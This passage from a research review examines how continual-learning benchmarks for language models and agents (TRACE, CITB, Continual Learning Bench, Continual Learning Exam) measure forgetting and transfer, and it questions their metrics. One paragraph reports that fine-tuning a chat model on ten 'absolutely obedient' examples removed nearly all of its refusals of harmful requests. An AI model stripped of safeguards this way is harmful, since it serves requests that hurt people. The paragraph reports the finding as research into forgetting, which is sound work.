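In SAPT's test, unlike in CITB, the average quadruples. Sentiment and question answering account for nearly three-quarters of the gain. The original T5 had no instruction tuning, and it scored only 4.5 on sentiment, probably because it was not writing the right labels at all. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what an answer in each category looks like. *KIF* (2024) reuses the test and reports an average of 28.0, so a second paper already uses the easier definition.

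CITB contains a smaller example of the same effect. Before training on either sequence, its model scored eight points higher on the mixed tasks than on the dialogue tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to categories, such as sentiment analysis, that the mixed sequence shares with the initial training.

Task categories are still only a rough guide to similarity. In *The Right Time Matters*, He, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B on 1,600 tasks and tracked its loss on 255 others. When they presented the training tasks one after another, the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly. They compared numerical representations of the texts and found that the drops came when training reached examples very similar to the test examples. They concluded that this generalisation is not truly zero-shot, and that similarity between individual examples predicts it better than human-defined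 task boundaries do.

They also found that most of the benefit of instruction tuning comes very early. On SuperNI, the average score on unseen tasks rose from about 15 to over 35 after only 160 training examples. These examples probably taught the model to carry out instructions using abilities it already had from pretraining, rather than teaching it many new skills.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language models trained to act in one environment handled harder problems in that environment well. They transferred less well to unseen environments, especially those that required different background knowledge or used a different interface.

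Researchers rarely hold out a skill, perhaps because it is difficult to list the skills a task requires. *CRMA* (2026) tries this on a small scale, testing a model after each stage of training with nine questions, five of them held out. The model's knowledge of individual words carried over to other subjects, and its ability to break down a goal partly did, but its ability to order several steps did not. Five held-out questions are far too few to establish a pattern, but distinguishing between these skills is still useful because a held-out task that needs only familiar words is a much easier test than one that needs a new procedure.

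### Where one task ends and another begins

Korte and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a stream of data has no tasks in it until someone divides it up, and there is no correct size for the pieces. For example, the same behaviour could reasonably be described as locomotion, running or extending a leg. In the benchmarks they reviewed, a single task can be a whole instruction-tuning dataset or telling apart two handwritten digits.

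A researcher can easily create unseen tasks without making a test harder. For example, they can divide one dataset of reviews into ten product types, train a model on nine and report success on the unseen tenth.

A measure of how similar the tasks are would help readers judge such claims, but benchmarks rarely include one. For most of the benchmarks in Korte and colleagues' review, the designers describe how they built the tasks but not how closely related the tasks are. Korte and colleagues found only one numerical measure, the forward transfer between every pair of tasks in a robotics benchmark, and its value depends on the model used to calculate it.

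A task held out of the training sequence may still closely resemble material in a language model's pretraining data. Developers usually do not publish this data, so outsiders cannot measure how similar the task is to it or rule out that the data includes the test itself.

### Held-out scores in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still measures only the trained tasks. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines the goal as the best average performance over the sequence. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) trains models on six GLUE tasks and deliberately leaves the scores on future tasks blank, so even forward transfer cannot be measured. *MCITlib* (2025), a software library for models that handle images and text, states that it does not yet measure the effect on a model's original ability to generalise.

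Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, did look outside the sequence. They trained four chat models on sequences of SuperNI tasks and tested them on four other datasets, which cover commonsense reasoning, following instructions and counting objects. They ran each outside test twice, first with no examples and then with five in the prompt. These are the results after a sequence of classification tasks:

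| Model | Forgetting of trained tasks | Change on outside tasks, no examples | Change on outside tasks, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.3 | −4.5 | −19.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.3 | −5.2 | −8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.7 | −0.8 | −5.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.9 | +2.4 | −4.9 |

The models' performance on the trained tasks hardly fell, and Mistral-7B improved slightly. But all four models became worse at using examples of tasks kept out of training, where Llama2-7B lost 19.6 points.

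Llama2-13B is the only model whose zero-shot score rose, and its results on counting objects suggest why. Before training on the sequence, it scored 15.1 with no examples and 43.2 with five, so it could already count much better than its zero-shot score implied. Afterwards, it scored 21.5 with no examples and 39.0 with five. The training probably taught it something about how to answer that it would otherwise have learned from the examples. The zero-shot test alone would have shown an improvement in counting, even though the five-shot score fell.

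Other studies have found equally large gaps between trained tasks and outside ones. In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025), a small language model trained with replay had backward transfer of just −1.4 on one task order but scored zero on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Training with O-LoRA led to slightly more forgetting (−3.5) but a HumanEval score of 13.4. O-LoRA was less successful in *LLaVA-c* (2025), where a model trained with it on five image-and-text tasks scored well on all five, but its score on an outside test of following instructions fell by 60%.

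Held-out results also depend on when the model is tested. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) measured held-out performance after each of five tasks. Training on a counting task reduced the average score from 0.76 to 0.63, and training on the next task, medical image questions, brought it back to 0.74. If the sequence had ended with counting, the drop would have looked severe and lasting. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) guards against this by running all of MMLU after each of its 15 tasks.

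*GeRe* (2025) offers a likely explanation for some of these recoveries. A model's scores on two sentence-inference tasks fell sharply after it was trained on COPA, a test of cause and effect whose instructions, unlike those of the other tasks, did not list the possible answers. The scores recovered once training returned to tasks whose instructions listed them. The model had apparently kept the skill but stopped answering in the expected form.

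## TRACE: what a model loses outside the training sequence

CITB used a small model that had little general ability to lose. In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) took five chat models that already followed instructions well and trained them on eight tasks in sequence. They then measured how abilities such as mathematics and factual knowledge had changed. When they trained all the weights without replay, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell below 5% in every model. It is less clear how much ability the models had lost, because training also changed how they wrote their answers.

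### Eight tasks and three change scores

Wang and colleagues thought the existing sequences were too easy for chat models. Most of the datasets test simple language understanding, and many were already in the collections developers use for instruction tuning. Earlier benchmarks also focused on the tasks in the sequence and neglected safety, instruction following and generalisation to new tasks.

They looked for difficult datasets that most models would not have trained on, and took 5,000 training and 2,000 test examples from each. The standard order is:

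| Dataset | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| C-STANCE | Judge whether a Chinese social-media post supports or opposes something | Accuracy |
| FOMC | Classify US central bank statements as hawkish, dovish or neutral | Accuracy |
| MeetingBank | Summarise city council meetings | ROUGE-L |
| Py150 | Write the next line of a Python program | Edit similarity |
| ScienceQA | Answer school science questions and give reasons | Accuracy |
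| NumGLUE-cm | Solve arithmetic problems | Accuracy |
| NumGLUE-ds | Solve arithmetic problems of another type | Accuracy |
| 20Minuten | Simplify German news articles | SARI, a simplification measure |

The models were Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Baichuan 2 with 7 billion.

Besides average performance and backward transfer, TRACE has three change scores, for general ability, instruction following and safety. Each uses the same formula:

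Change = the mean, over i = 1 to M, of R(t,i) − R(0,i)

R(0,i) is the original model's score on outside test i, R(t,i) is its score after training on t tasks, and M is the number of outside tests. TRACE uses six outside tests of general ability: MMLU, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), BBH (difficult reasoning problems), TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense).

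Wang and colleagues define the scores for instruction following and safety this way, but they report wins, ties and losses instead. They used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with the original model's.

### What the models lost

These are the results for the two Llama 2 models, in per cent except for the last column, which is in percentage points:

| Model and method | Eight trained tasks | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TyDiQA | Mean change, six outside tests |
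|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 38.9 (six examples in the prompt) | 26.1 | 40.2 | 46.6 | 23.5 | – |
| 7B, all weights | 48.7 | 3.5 | 30.1 | 46.4 | 33.2 | −2.6 |
| 7B, low-rank adaptation | 12.7 | 14.7 | 33.6 | 42.3 | 21.7 | −7.0 |
| 7B, replay | 55.5 | 3.0 | 36.6 | 47.0 | 31.6 | −2.3 |
| 13B, original | 41.9 (six examples in the prompt) | 43.1 | 49.7 | 54.6 | 27.7 | – |
| 13B, all weights | 49.9 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 41.9 | 32.3 | −13.3 |
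| 13B, low-rank adaptation | 28.0 | 24.7 | 39.0 | 50.6 | 26.9 | −7.8 |
| 13B, replay | 56.6 | 3.0 | 36.5 | 47.7 | 32.5 | −9.3 |

The abstract of *TRACE* reports that the 13B model's score on GSM8K fell from 28.8% to 2%. The full results give 43.1% before training and 2.1% afterwards, and the appendix repeats the 43.1% figure, so the fall was probably about 41 points rather than 27.

Replay gave all five models their best average score on the trained tasks, with slightly positive backward transfer. A paper that reported only those two measures would show no forgetting, even though the model's GSM8K score had fallen sharply. On the 13B model, low-rank adaptation did worst on the trained tasks but lost the least performance outside them.

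The mean change can also hide a large loss. With all its weights trained, the 7B model lost 22.6 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on BBH, but gains on TyDiQA and BoolQ limited the mean change to −2.6 points.

Instruction following declined with every method, most of all with low-rank adaptation. *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) reports that the original 7B model won 94% of comparisons with the version trained with low-rank adaptation. Safety changed much less, with ties in 86% to 98% of comparisons. The safety prompts all concerned hateful speech, so these results are limited evidence about other kinds of harmful request.

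### Training with written reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested reasoning on BBH after each task. Scores rose after ScienceQA, whose answers include an explanation, and fell after the other tasks. They fell even after the arithmetic tasks, perhaps because the answers there are numbers with no working.

TRACE therefore used GPT-4 to write out the reasoning for 500 examples of each task, and checked it against the correct answers. After training on these examples one task after another, the 7B Llama model averaged 46.6% on the eight tasks. It averaged 23.0% when trained on the same number of examples without written reasoning, and 48.7% when trained on 5,000 such examples per task.

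On GSM8K, the model trained with reasoning scored 12.7 points higher than the one trained without it, which implies a score of about 16%, still well below the original model's 26.1%. The model trained without reasoning appears to have had 5,000 examples per task, so part of the gain may come from the reasoning model's smaller amount of training. In the instruction-following test, the model trained with reasoning lost 50% of comparisons to the original model, down from 58% without reasoning.

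### Lost ability or a changed answer format

The scores on FOMC suggest that some apparent forgetting has little to do with knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, repeated the TRACE sequence with Llama 3 8B and saw the same strange pattern as Wang and colleagues. These are accuracies on FOMC in per cent:

| After training on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B, written reasoning | Llama 3 8B |
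|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC | 73.5 | 62.1 | 71.3 |
| MeetingBank | 67.0 | 47.6 | 29.8 |
| Py150 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 37.1 |
| ScienceQA | 0.0 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| NumGLUE-cm | 59.5 | 54.2 | 62.4 |

FOMC has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A score of zero suggests that the model was answering in the wrong form, as with BART's low scores in CLIF. Examples in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) show why this could happen. A ScienceQA answer is a letter followed by reasons, while a FOMC answer is the letter alone. *SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRACE's scoring requires an exact match on classification tasks such as FOMC, so a correct letter followed by an explanation would count as wrong.

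When the FOMC answers also contained reasoning, the collapse came one task earlier, after code completion, and ScienceQA reversed it instead of causing it. This is good evidence that the form of the answers matters.

It also means the final average depends heavily on where the sequence stops. Wang and colleagues tried a second order that ended with ScienceQA, and the 7B model averaged 32.9% instead of 48.7%. Its final accuracy on both FOMC and C-STANCE was zero. If the model had kept the accuracy it had on those two tasks just before training on ScienceQA, the average would have been about 46%.

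The poor result for low-rank adaptation on the 7B model follows a similar pattern. The model's average score on the first seven tasks fell from 34% to 9% while it learned the last task, German simplification, and its scores on three of those seven ended at exactly zero. These runs also used a learning rate ten times higher than full training did and, on most tasks, more passes through the data, so they are weak evidence that low-rank adaptation itself causes more forgetting.

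Zheng and colleagues call this kind of drop spurious forgetting: the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task. To separate the two, they trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies, which ensured that it could not have learned the facts anywhere else. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model read about 100,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and a university.
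2. It learned to answer questions about those people.
3. It learned about 20,000 new people and answered questions about them.
4. The researchers retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on the new people. After the retraining in step 4, it returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% if the model had first finished learning about the new people. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts.

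Freezing the model's lowest layers while it learned about the new people raised its accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without using any stored data. Replaying 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. On TRACE, freezing the bottom three layers of Llama 3 8B raised the final average from 47.4% to 53.2%. But accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 59% to about 24% after later tasks and never recovered, with or without frozen layers.

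Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in safety training. They trained the 7B Llama 2 chat model on ten examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant, and the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 0% to 99.8%. Training on ten refusals lowered the share to 0.8%. Ten refusals could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests are harmful, so it had probably kept most of its ability to recognise them.

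It is harder to judge whether the fall on GSM8K is also spurious. The arithmetic tasks in TRACE train a model to answer with only a number, and a model that skips the working will get many multi-step problems wrong even if it could solve them step by step. MMLU, PIQA and BoolQ are less sensitive to the answer format, because the researchers compare the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading what the model writes. After full training, the 7B model's scores on these tests either hardly changed or improved.

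However, the GSM8K prompt includes eight worked solutions, and the trained models still failed. They may have become worse at using examples, as Jiang and colleagues found with other task sequences. The 13B model also lost 12.7 points on MMLU, which badly formatted answers cannot explain. A change in how the 7B model answers may account for much of its loss in mathematics, but the damage to the 13B model seems wider. Retraining both the original and the trained model on a small set of worked solutions, then testing them on new problems, would help show whether the trained model lost mathematical ability or only changed how it answers.

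Someone who needs the model to do mathematics is no better off if the ability is hidden rather than lost. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since a few examples may restore a format but not lost knowledge.

### Old abilities and new tasks

A change score is good for detecting damage because it compares the same model before and after the training sequence. It is poor evidence that the sequence prepared the model for new tasks because, like the held-out score in Continual-T0, it mostly measures abilities the original model already had. A model not trained on the sequence would score zero, which is better than any of the 15 trained models in *TRACE* scored on general ability.

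A gain also does not necessarily mean that the model learned something useful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the improvement on TyDiQA came from the Chinese and German training data, but training can also change the length or form of an answer. After low-rank adaptation, the share of the 13B model's Thai answers that were exactly correct rose from 0.5% to 10.1%, while its F1 score, which also credits partial matches, fell slightly from 27.2 to 26.8. The model wrote more answers in the expected form, but its answers were no closer to the right ones on average.

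To show that training on the sequence had helped, TRACE would need a comparison like CLIF's, in which the original and trained models learn unfamiliar tasks from the same few examples. It has no such test, even though it lists generalisation to new tasks among the things that earlier benchmarks neglected.

### Does reinforcement learning do less damage?

The methods in *TRACE* all use supervised training on answers written by someone else, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two when they performed similarly on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's answer probabilities on the new task, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions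 close to the original model.

Later work supports the main finding but complicates the explanation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions. Supervised training taught the task faster but damaged earlier abilities more, and the divergence did not fully predict the damage.

The training data may matter more than the algorithm. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compares methods for teaching jigsaw puzzles to models that handle images and text. Supervised training on answers without reasoning caused severe forgetting. Supervised training on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting and reached similar accuracy on the puzzles. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers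 a possible reason. It shows in a simple linear model that learning the style of correct answers can disrupt earlier correct predictions.

Like TRACE, these studies measure which abilities a model loses outside the training task, but they concern a single new task or a simplified model. They do not establish how much of those abilities reinforcement learning would preserve over TRACE's eight tasks.

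Chen and colleagues applied part of the idea to TRACE but kept supervised training. They replayed the model's own best answers to old questions instead of the reference answers. On Qwen2.5-7B with a 1% replay budget, this raised backward transfer from −4.3 with ordinary replay to −2.3, and average accuracy from 62.6% to 65.5%. With a 10% budget, backward transfer was still better than with ordinary replay, but average accuracy was almost the same.

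They describe preserving the ability to follow instructions as the "practically meaningful objective", but they measure only average accuracy and backward transfer on the eight tasks, so their results don't show whether the method meets that objective.

### A broad benchmark used as a narrow one

*SAE-FD*, another example, breaks a model's internal activity into separate features and penalises changes to those that mattered for earlier tasks. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 52.7% on TRACE with backward transfer of −0.46, ahead of the other methods in their comparison. Neither metric would reveal a collapse in mathematical performance like the one in the original study.

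Average performance and backward transfer are also the main TRACE metrics in *CRAFT* (2026), *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) and *Learning an Anchored Prompt Space for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2026). *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* adds accuracy immediately after each task, and *CoDe-LoRA* (2026) adds an analysis of forward transfer. Both additions still cover only tasks in the training sequence. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) uses only six of the eight tasks and scores them all with ROUGE-L, which makes its results hard to compare with the others.

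Some papers keep the wider tests. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports six tests of general ability and finds that continual learning often reduces that ability. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) also assesses general abilities after training. *LiT* (2026) instead uses two other tests, IFEval for following instructions and HumanEval for writing programs.

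*Sculpting Subspaces* covers general ability, instruction following and safety. Its method restricts weight updates to directions that matter less to the existing model. It improved the 7B Llama 2 model's scores on four of the six general tests, but the GSM8K score fell from 26.1% to 7.7%. The mean change across the six tests was only −0.6 points, but the paper reports each test separately, which makes the GSM8K loss visible.

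Its comparison on the trained tasks is less reliable. It gives ordinary sequential training an average of 23.0%, which matches the run with 500 examples per task in *TRACE*, but a backward transfer of −8.3, which matches the run with 5,000. It also lists O-LoRA's backward transfer as a gain of 6.2, but this was almost certainly a loss, because the original table prints losses without a minus sign.

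## Agent benchmarks of 2026 that measure improvement with experience

TRACE measures how a model's abilities change when training updates its weights. Many newer systems instead learn by carrying experience from one job to the next as text, without changing their weights. These systems are agents, language models that can act by running commands or querying databases.

Two benchmarks published in 2026 test whether agents improve with experience. Continual Learning Bench compares each agent with a version of itself that starts every problem afresh, which helps separate learning from prior ability. Continual Learning Exam covers a much wider range of work but does not make this comparison. Neither benchmark shows whether experience helps with an unfamiliar kind of task.

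### Learning without changing weights

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, describe both kinds of learning with one formula:

(θ(n+1), s(n+1)) = U(θ(n), s(n), e(n))

Here θ(n) is the model's weights, s(n) is whatever the system stores outside them, e(n) is its new experience, and U is the procedure that updates the system. If the weights are frozen, only s changes.

The simplest form of s is the context, the text a model reads before it responds, which can include a full record of its earlier work. Some agents write notes to themselves instead, or save memories in a database and retrieve a few relevant ones for each new problem. Anthropic (2026) describes a process called dreaming, which checks and enriches an agent's memory between sessions.

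The accuracy matrix assumes that training and testing are separate, so it does not suit these agents, which learn from the same problems they are tested on. An agent that received the same database question twice could look up its first answer. An experimenter could restore the old memory after each test, but filling in the matrix for a sequence of 40 questions would take 1,600 tests instead of 40.

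Forgetting is also different, because an agent cannot permanently lose what it knew beforehand. Deleting its memory restores the original model exactly. But according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a growing memory can still make an agent worse, because the agent may retrieve irrelevant entries or apply old lessons after the tasks have changed.

### Six tasks with something to discover

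Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built six tasks, each a sequence of related problems:

| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the code is and how to run the tests | Correct fixes in fewer steps |
| Mapping radio channels | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true map |
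| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Risk factors shared by five studies | Improvement over a flat estimate |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | Table names, units and gaps in the data | Correct answers with fewer queries |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Forecast accuracy |

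The environment sometimes changes partway through. In the database task, for example, a migration after question 20 renames a table and adds new price data while leaving the old prices in place.

Each task had to leave room for improvement, contain hidden structure shared by its problems, and give the agent information it could use to learn that structure. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa says his team did not simply put existing tests in a row because solving one problem from a mathematics competition does little to help with the next. Nobody could therefore judge a system's ability to learn from its lack of improvement on such a sequence. The same objection applies to many of the text sequences in earlier sections, whose designers had not shown that one dataset should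 help with another.

### Gain

A high total reward may only mean that the underlying model was good to begin with. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system in two ways. The stateful version keeps its experience from one problem to the next, and the stateless version starts each problem with its memory wiped. For problem t:

Gain(t) = stateful reward(t) − stateless reward(t)

To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

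Normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) / (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

In the database task, an agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries before answering. A correct answer after q queries earns 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Suppose an agent answers three questions correctly:

| Question | Queries with memory | Reward | Queries without memory | Reward | Gain |
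|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The stateless run shows that question 3 was much harder than question 2, so experience helped more on question 3, even though the reward with memory was the same on both. Judged only by its reward with memory, the agent would seem to have stopped learning. The average reward is 0.733 with memory and 0.467 without it, so the normalised gain is (0.733 − 0.467) / (1 − 0.467) = 50%.

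The comparison uses the same logic as CLIF's test of BART without the training sequence. Both runs face the same problems, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

In the radio task, channels fall silent for long periods, and a stateless agent cannot know about a channel missing from the current scan. Without memory, all 12 systems scored almost the same, about 19.8 out of 90. This is good evidence that the task does not reward prior ability, but much of the gain from memory may come from keeping a list of channels rather than from any deeper learning.

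### Full context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested four ways of carrying experience forward, along with two coding agents. Full context keeps the whole history in the model's context, while Notepad lets the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, condense their history when it grows too long.

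These are averages over the six tasks, except for cost, which is the total for one run through all six. Normalised reward uses GPT-5.4 without memory as its zero point, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals:

| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost of a full run (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
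| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
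| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest reward and the highest gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history in context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The evidence for this is fairly strong in the case of ACE, which cost the most and gained little. It is weaker for Mem0, which had a lower reward than full context but practically the same gain when both used GPT-5.4. The figures on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, are somewhat different and put Mem0 ahead on gain, 22.4% to 18.9%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than full context on both reward and gain.

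The sequences are also short enough to favour full context. Asawa wonders whether full context would do worse over hundreds or thousands of problems. He suggests that written notes may cause problems because a model treats them as settled and is slower to revise them.

The confidence intervals leave out variation between runs of the stateless baseline. Asawa and colleagues ran most stateful systems five times on each task but the stateless versions only once, so a baseline score that was low by chance would inflate the gain. On the bug-fixing task, GPT-5.4's total reward without experience ranged from 8.1 in the Mem0 set-up to 10.0 in the ACE set-up. Mem0 had the larger gain, 3.0 against 1.6, but ACE had the higher reward with experience. The set-ups use different prompts, so not all of this range is noise, but it is large compared with the gains.

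The overall averages can also be misleading, as the decaScore was. Claude Opus 4.7 with full context averaged 10.2% over the six tasks, but would have averaged about 22% without the disease task. The best possible reward on that task is so small that a slightly poor result produced a normalised score of about −50%.

Five of the 12 systems did worse at poker with experience than without it, whereas all 12 improved at forecasting sales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over 120 hands of poker without memory, but only 115 when it kept notes.

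Few results are available for newer models. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the 12 original systems. Asawa says in an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026) that Anthropic ran the benchmark on its newer Fable model and that it did better than Opus and Sonnet, but he gives no scores. Anthropic separately reports that a file-based memory improved Fable 5's performance at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This comparison is similar to gain but covers only one game.

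### Overreacting and failing to reuse knowledge

Asawa and colleagues describe two common failures, the first of which is overfitting to recent observations. In the sales task, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Each time, the agent gave the latest result more weight than everything it had seen about the long-term trend. The overall score had only fallen from 0.945 to 0.936, so the agent made a large change in response to weak evidence.

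The second failure is that agents do not reuse knowledge from earlier problems. In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The data in study 15 lacked the variables, such as family history, that defined 28 of the groups. Earlier studies had included those variables, but the agent decided that the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate. It scored 0.005 on that problem, while the best achievable average for the task is 0.162.

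The paper calls the second case a failure of plasticity, but under the paper's definitions it looks more like a failure of stability, since the agent had useful old information and did not apply it.

Asawa reports a related problem in the database task, where agents struggled to revise what they had learned about the database even when told explicitly about a migration.

### Continual Learning Exam

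Continual Learning Exam is larger and closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 roles in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. Each task is a sequence of five assignments, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next.

In one ladder, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. It first lists the bug fixes in newer versions, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, reviews their security, and writes a notice for customers. The later assignments draw on the earlier ones. Files and changes to simulated applications, such as email and shared drives, carry over within a ladder. The agent's own memory also carries over from one ladder to the next, and the ladders follow a fixed order.

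Zhao and colleagues ran each system through the whole exam under two sets of rules. In Trial 1, the system could submit once per level. In Trial 2, a system that failed a level was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. If it failed again, all the remaining levels in that ladder counted as failures.

These are results for seven of the 17 combinations of model and agent software, in per cent:

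| Agent software | Model | Levels passed, Trial 1 | Levels passed, Trial 2 | First level passed, Trial 2 | All five passed, Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 85.8 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 74.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 65.0 | 17.5 |
| Hermes-Agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 62.5 | 15.8 |
| Hermes-Agent | Qwen3.8-Max | 25.7 | 26.7 | 74.2 | 2.5 |
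| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7 | 24.0 | 59.2 | 5.8 |
| OpenClaw | GLM 5.3 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 27.5 | 2.5 |

Scores depended considerably on the agent software. Hermes-Agent beat OpenClaw with all six models tested on both, by an average of 11.4 percentage points in Trial 2. Hermes-Agent may manage memory better, but the two programs could also differ in how they plan or use tools.

Newer models did not always score higher. In Trial 2 with Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 23.5% of levels, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 33.7%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7%. The study includes no GPT-6 or Claude Fable model, so its best score may not be the best that agents could achieve by the end of 2026.

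### Learning or harder levels?

The Exam's scores cannot show how much an agent learned, because Zhao and colleagues did not run a version without experience. The difference between the two trials measures the combined effect of feedback and a second attempt. An agent with a 60% chance of passing a level on each independent attempt would pass at least once in two attempts 84% of the time, even if it learned nothing from the first.

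The drop from the first level to the fifth is no better as a measure. An agent can pass the fifth level only after passing the other four, so the pass rate can never rise from one level to the next. A submission must also meet every item on a checklist, which grows from an average of 18.7 items at the first level to 36.8 at the fifth. If an agent had a 98% chance of meeting each item independently, its chance of passing would fall from about 69% to 48% with no change in its ability.

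Among agents that had passed the previous level, the pass rate rose at higher levels. In Trial 2, the median went from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. Experience may have helped, but the remaining tasks were also those on which the agents had already done well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these rates combine both effects.

They propose wiping the agent's memory before each ladder as a control, which would measure the benefit of experience from other ladders. Their software can also start an agent at any level with the necessary earlier files in place, which could serve as a control for learning within a ladder. Comparing that agent with one that had worked up to the same level would give something close to gain.

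### How reliable is the grader?

A language-model agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash grades each submission against a checklist written by a person. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of 732 items from 60 submissions.

That is high for individual items, but one mistaken "no" is enough to fail a level. With an average of 26.9 items per level and independent errors, the grader would judge every item correctly only about 42% of the time. Pass/fail results are probably more reliable than this, because errors are likely to cluster on a few ambiguous items, and many would not change the result for work that fails for other reasons. The score depends on whether each level passes, but Zhao and colleagues report agreement on individual items instead. The submissions they checked also averaged 12 items each, less than half the benchmark's average.

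The grader gave 553 of 556 items the same result in all three runs, so grading the same work again would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

Agents themselves vary more. OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 11.3% of levels in Trial 1 but 10.0% in Trial 2, despite the feedback and extra attempts. Small differences between systems may therefore be noise.

### Does experience carry over to new tasks?

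In Continual Learning Bench, later problems are new but belong to the same task. The benchmark is designed around hidden structure that a model could not know from general training. For example, an agent might learn that one database stores electronics prices in cents, which saves time on the next question but is useless with another company's database. Learning to check the units in any unfamiliar database would be more general, but the overall gain does not distinguish between these two kinds of learning.

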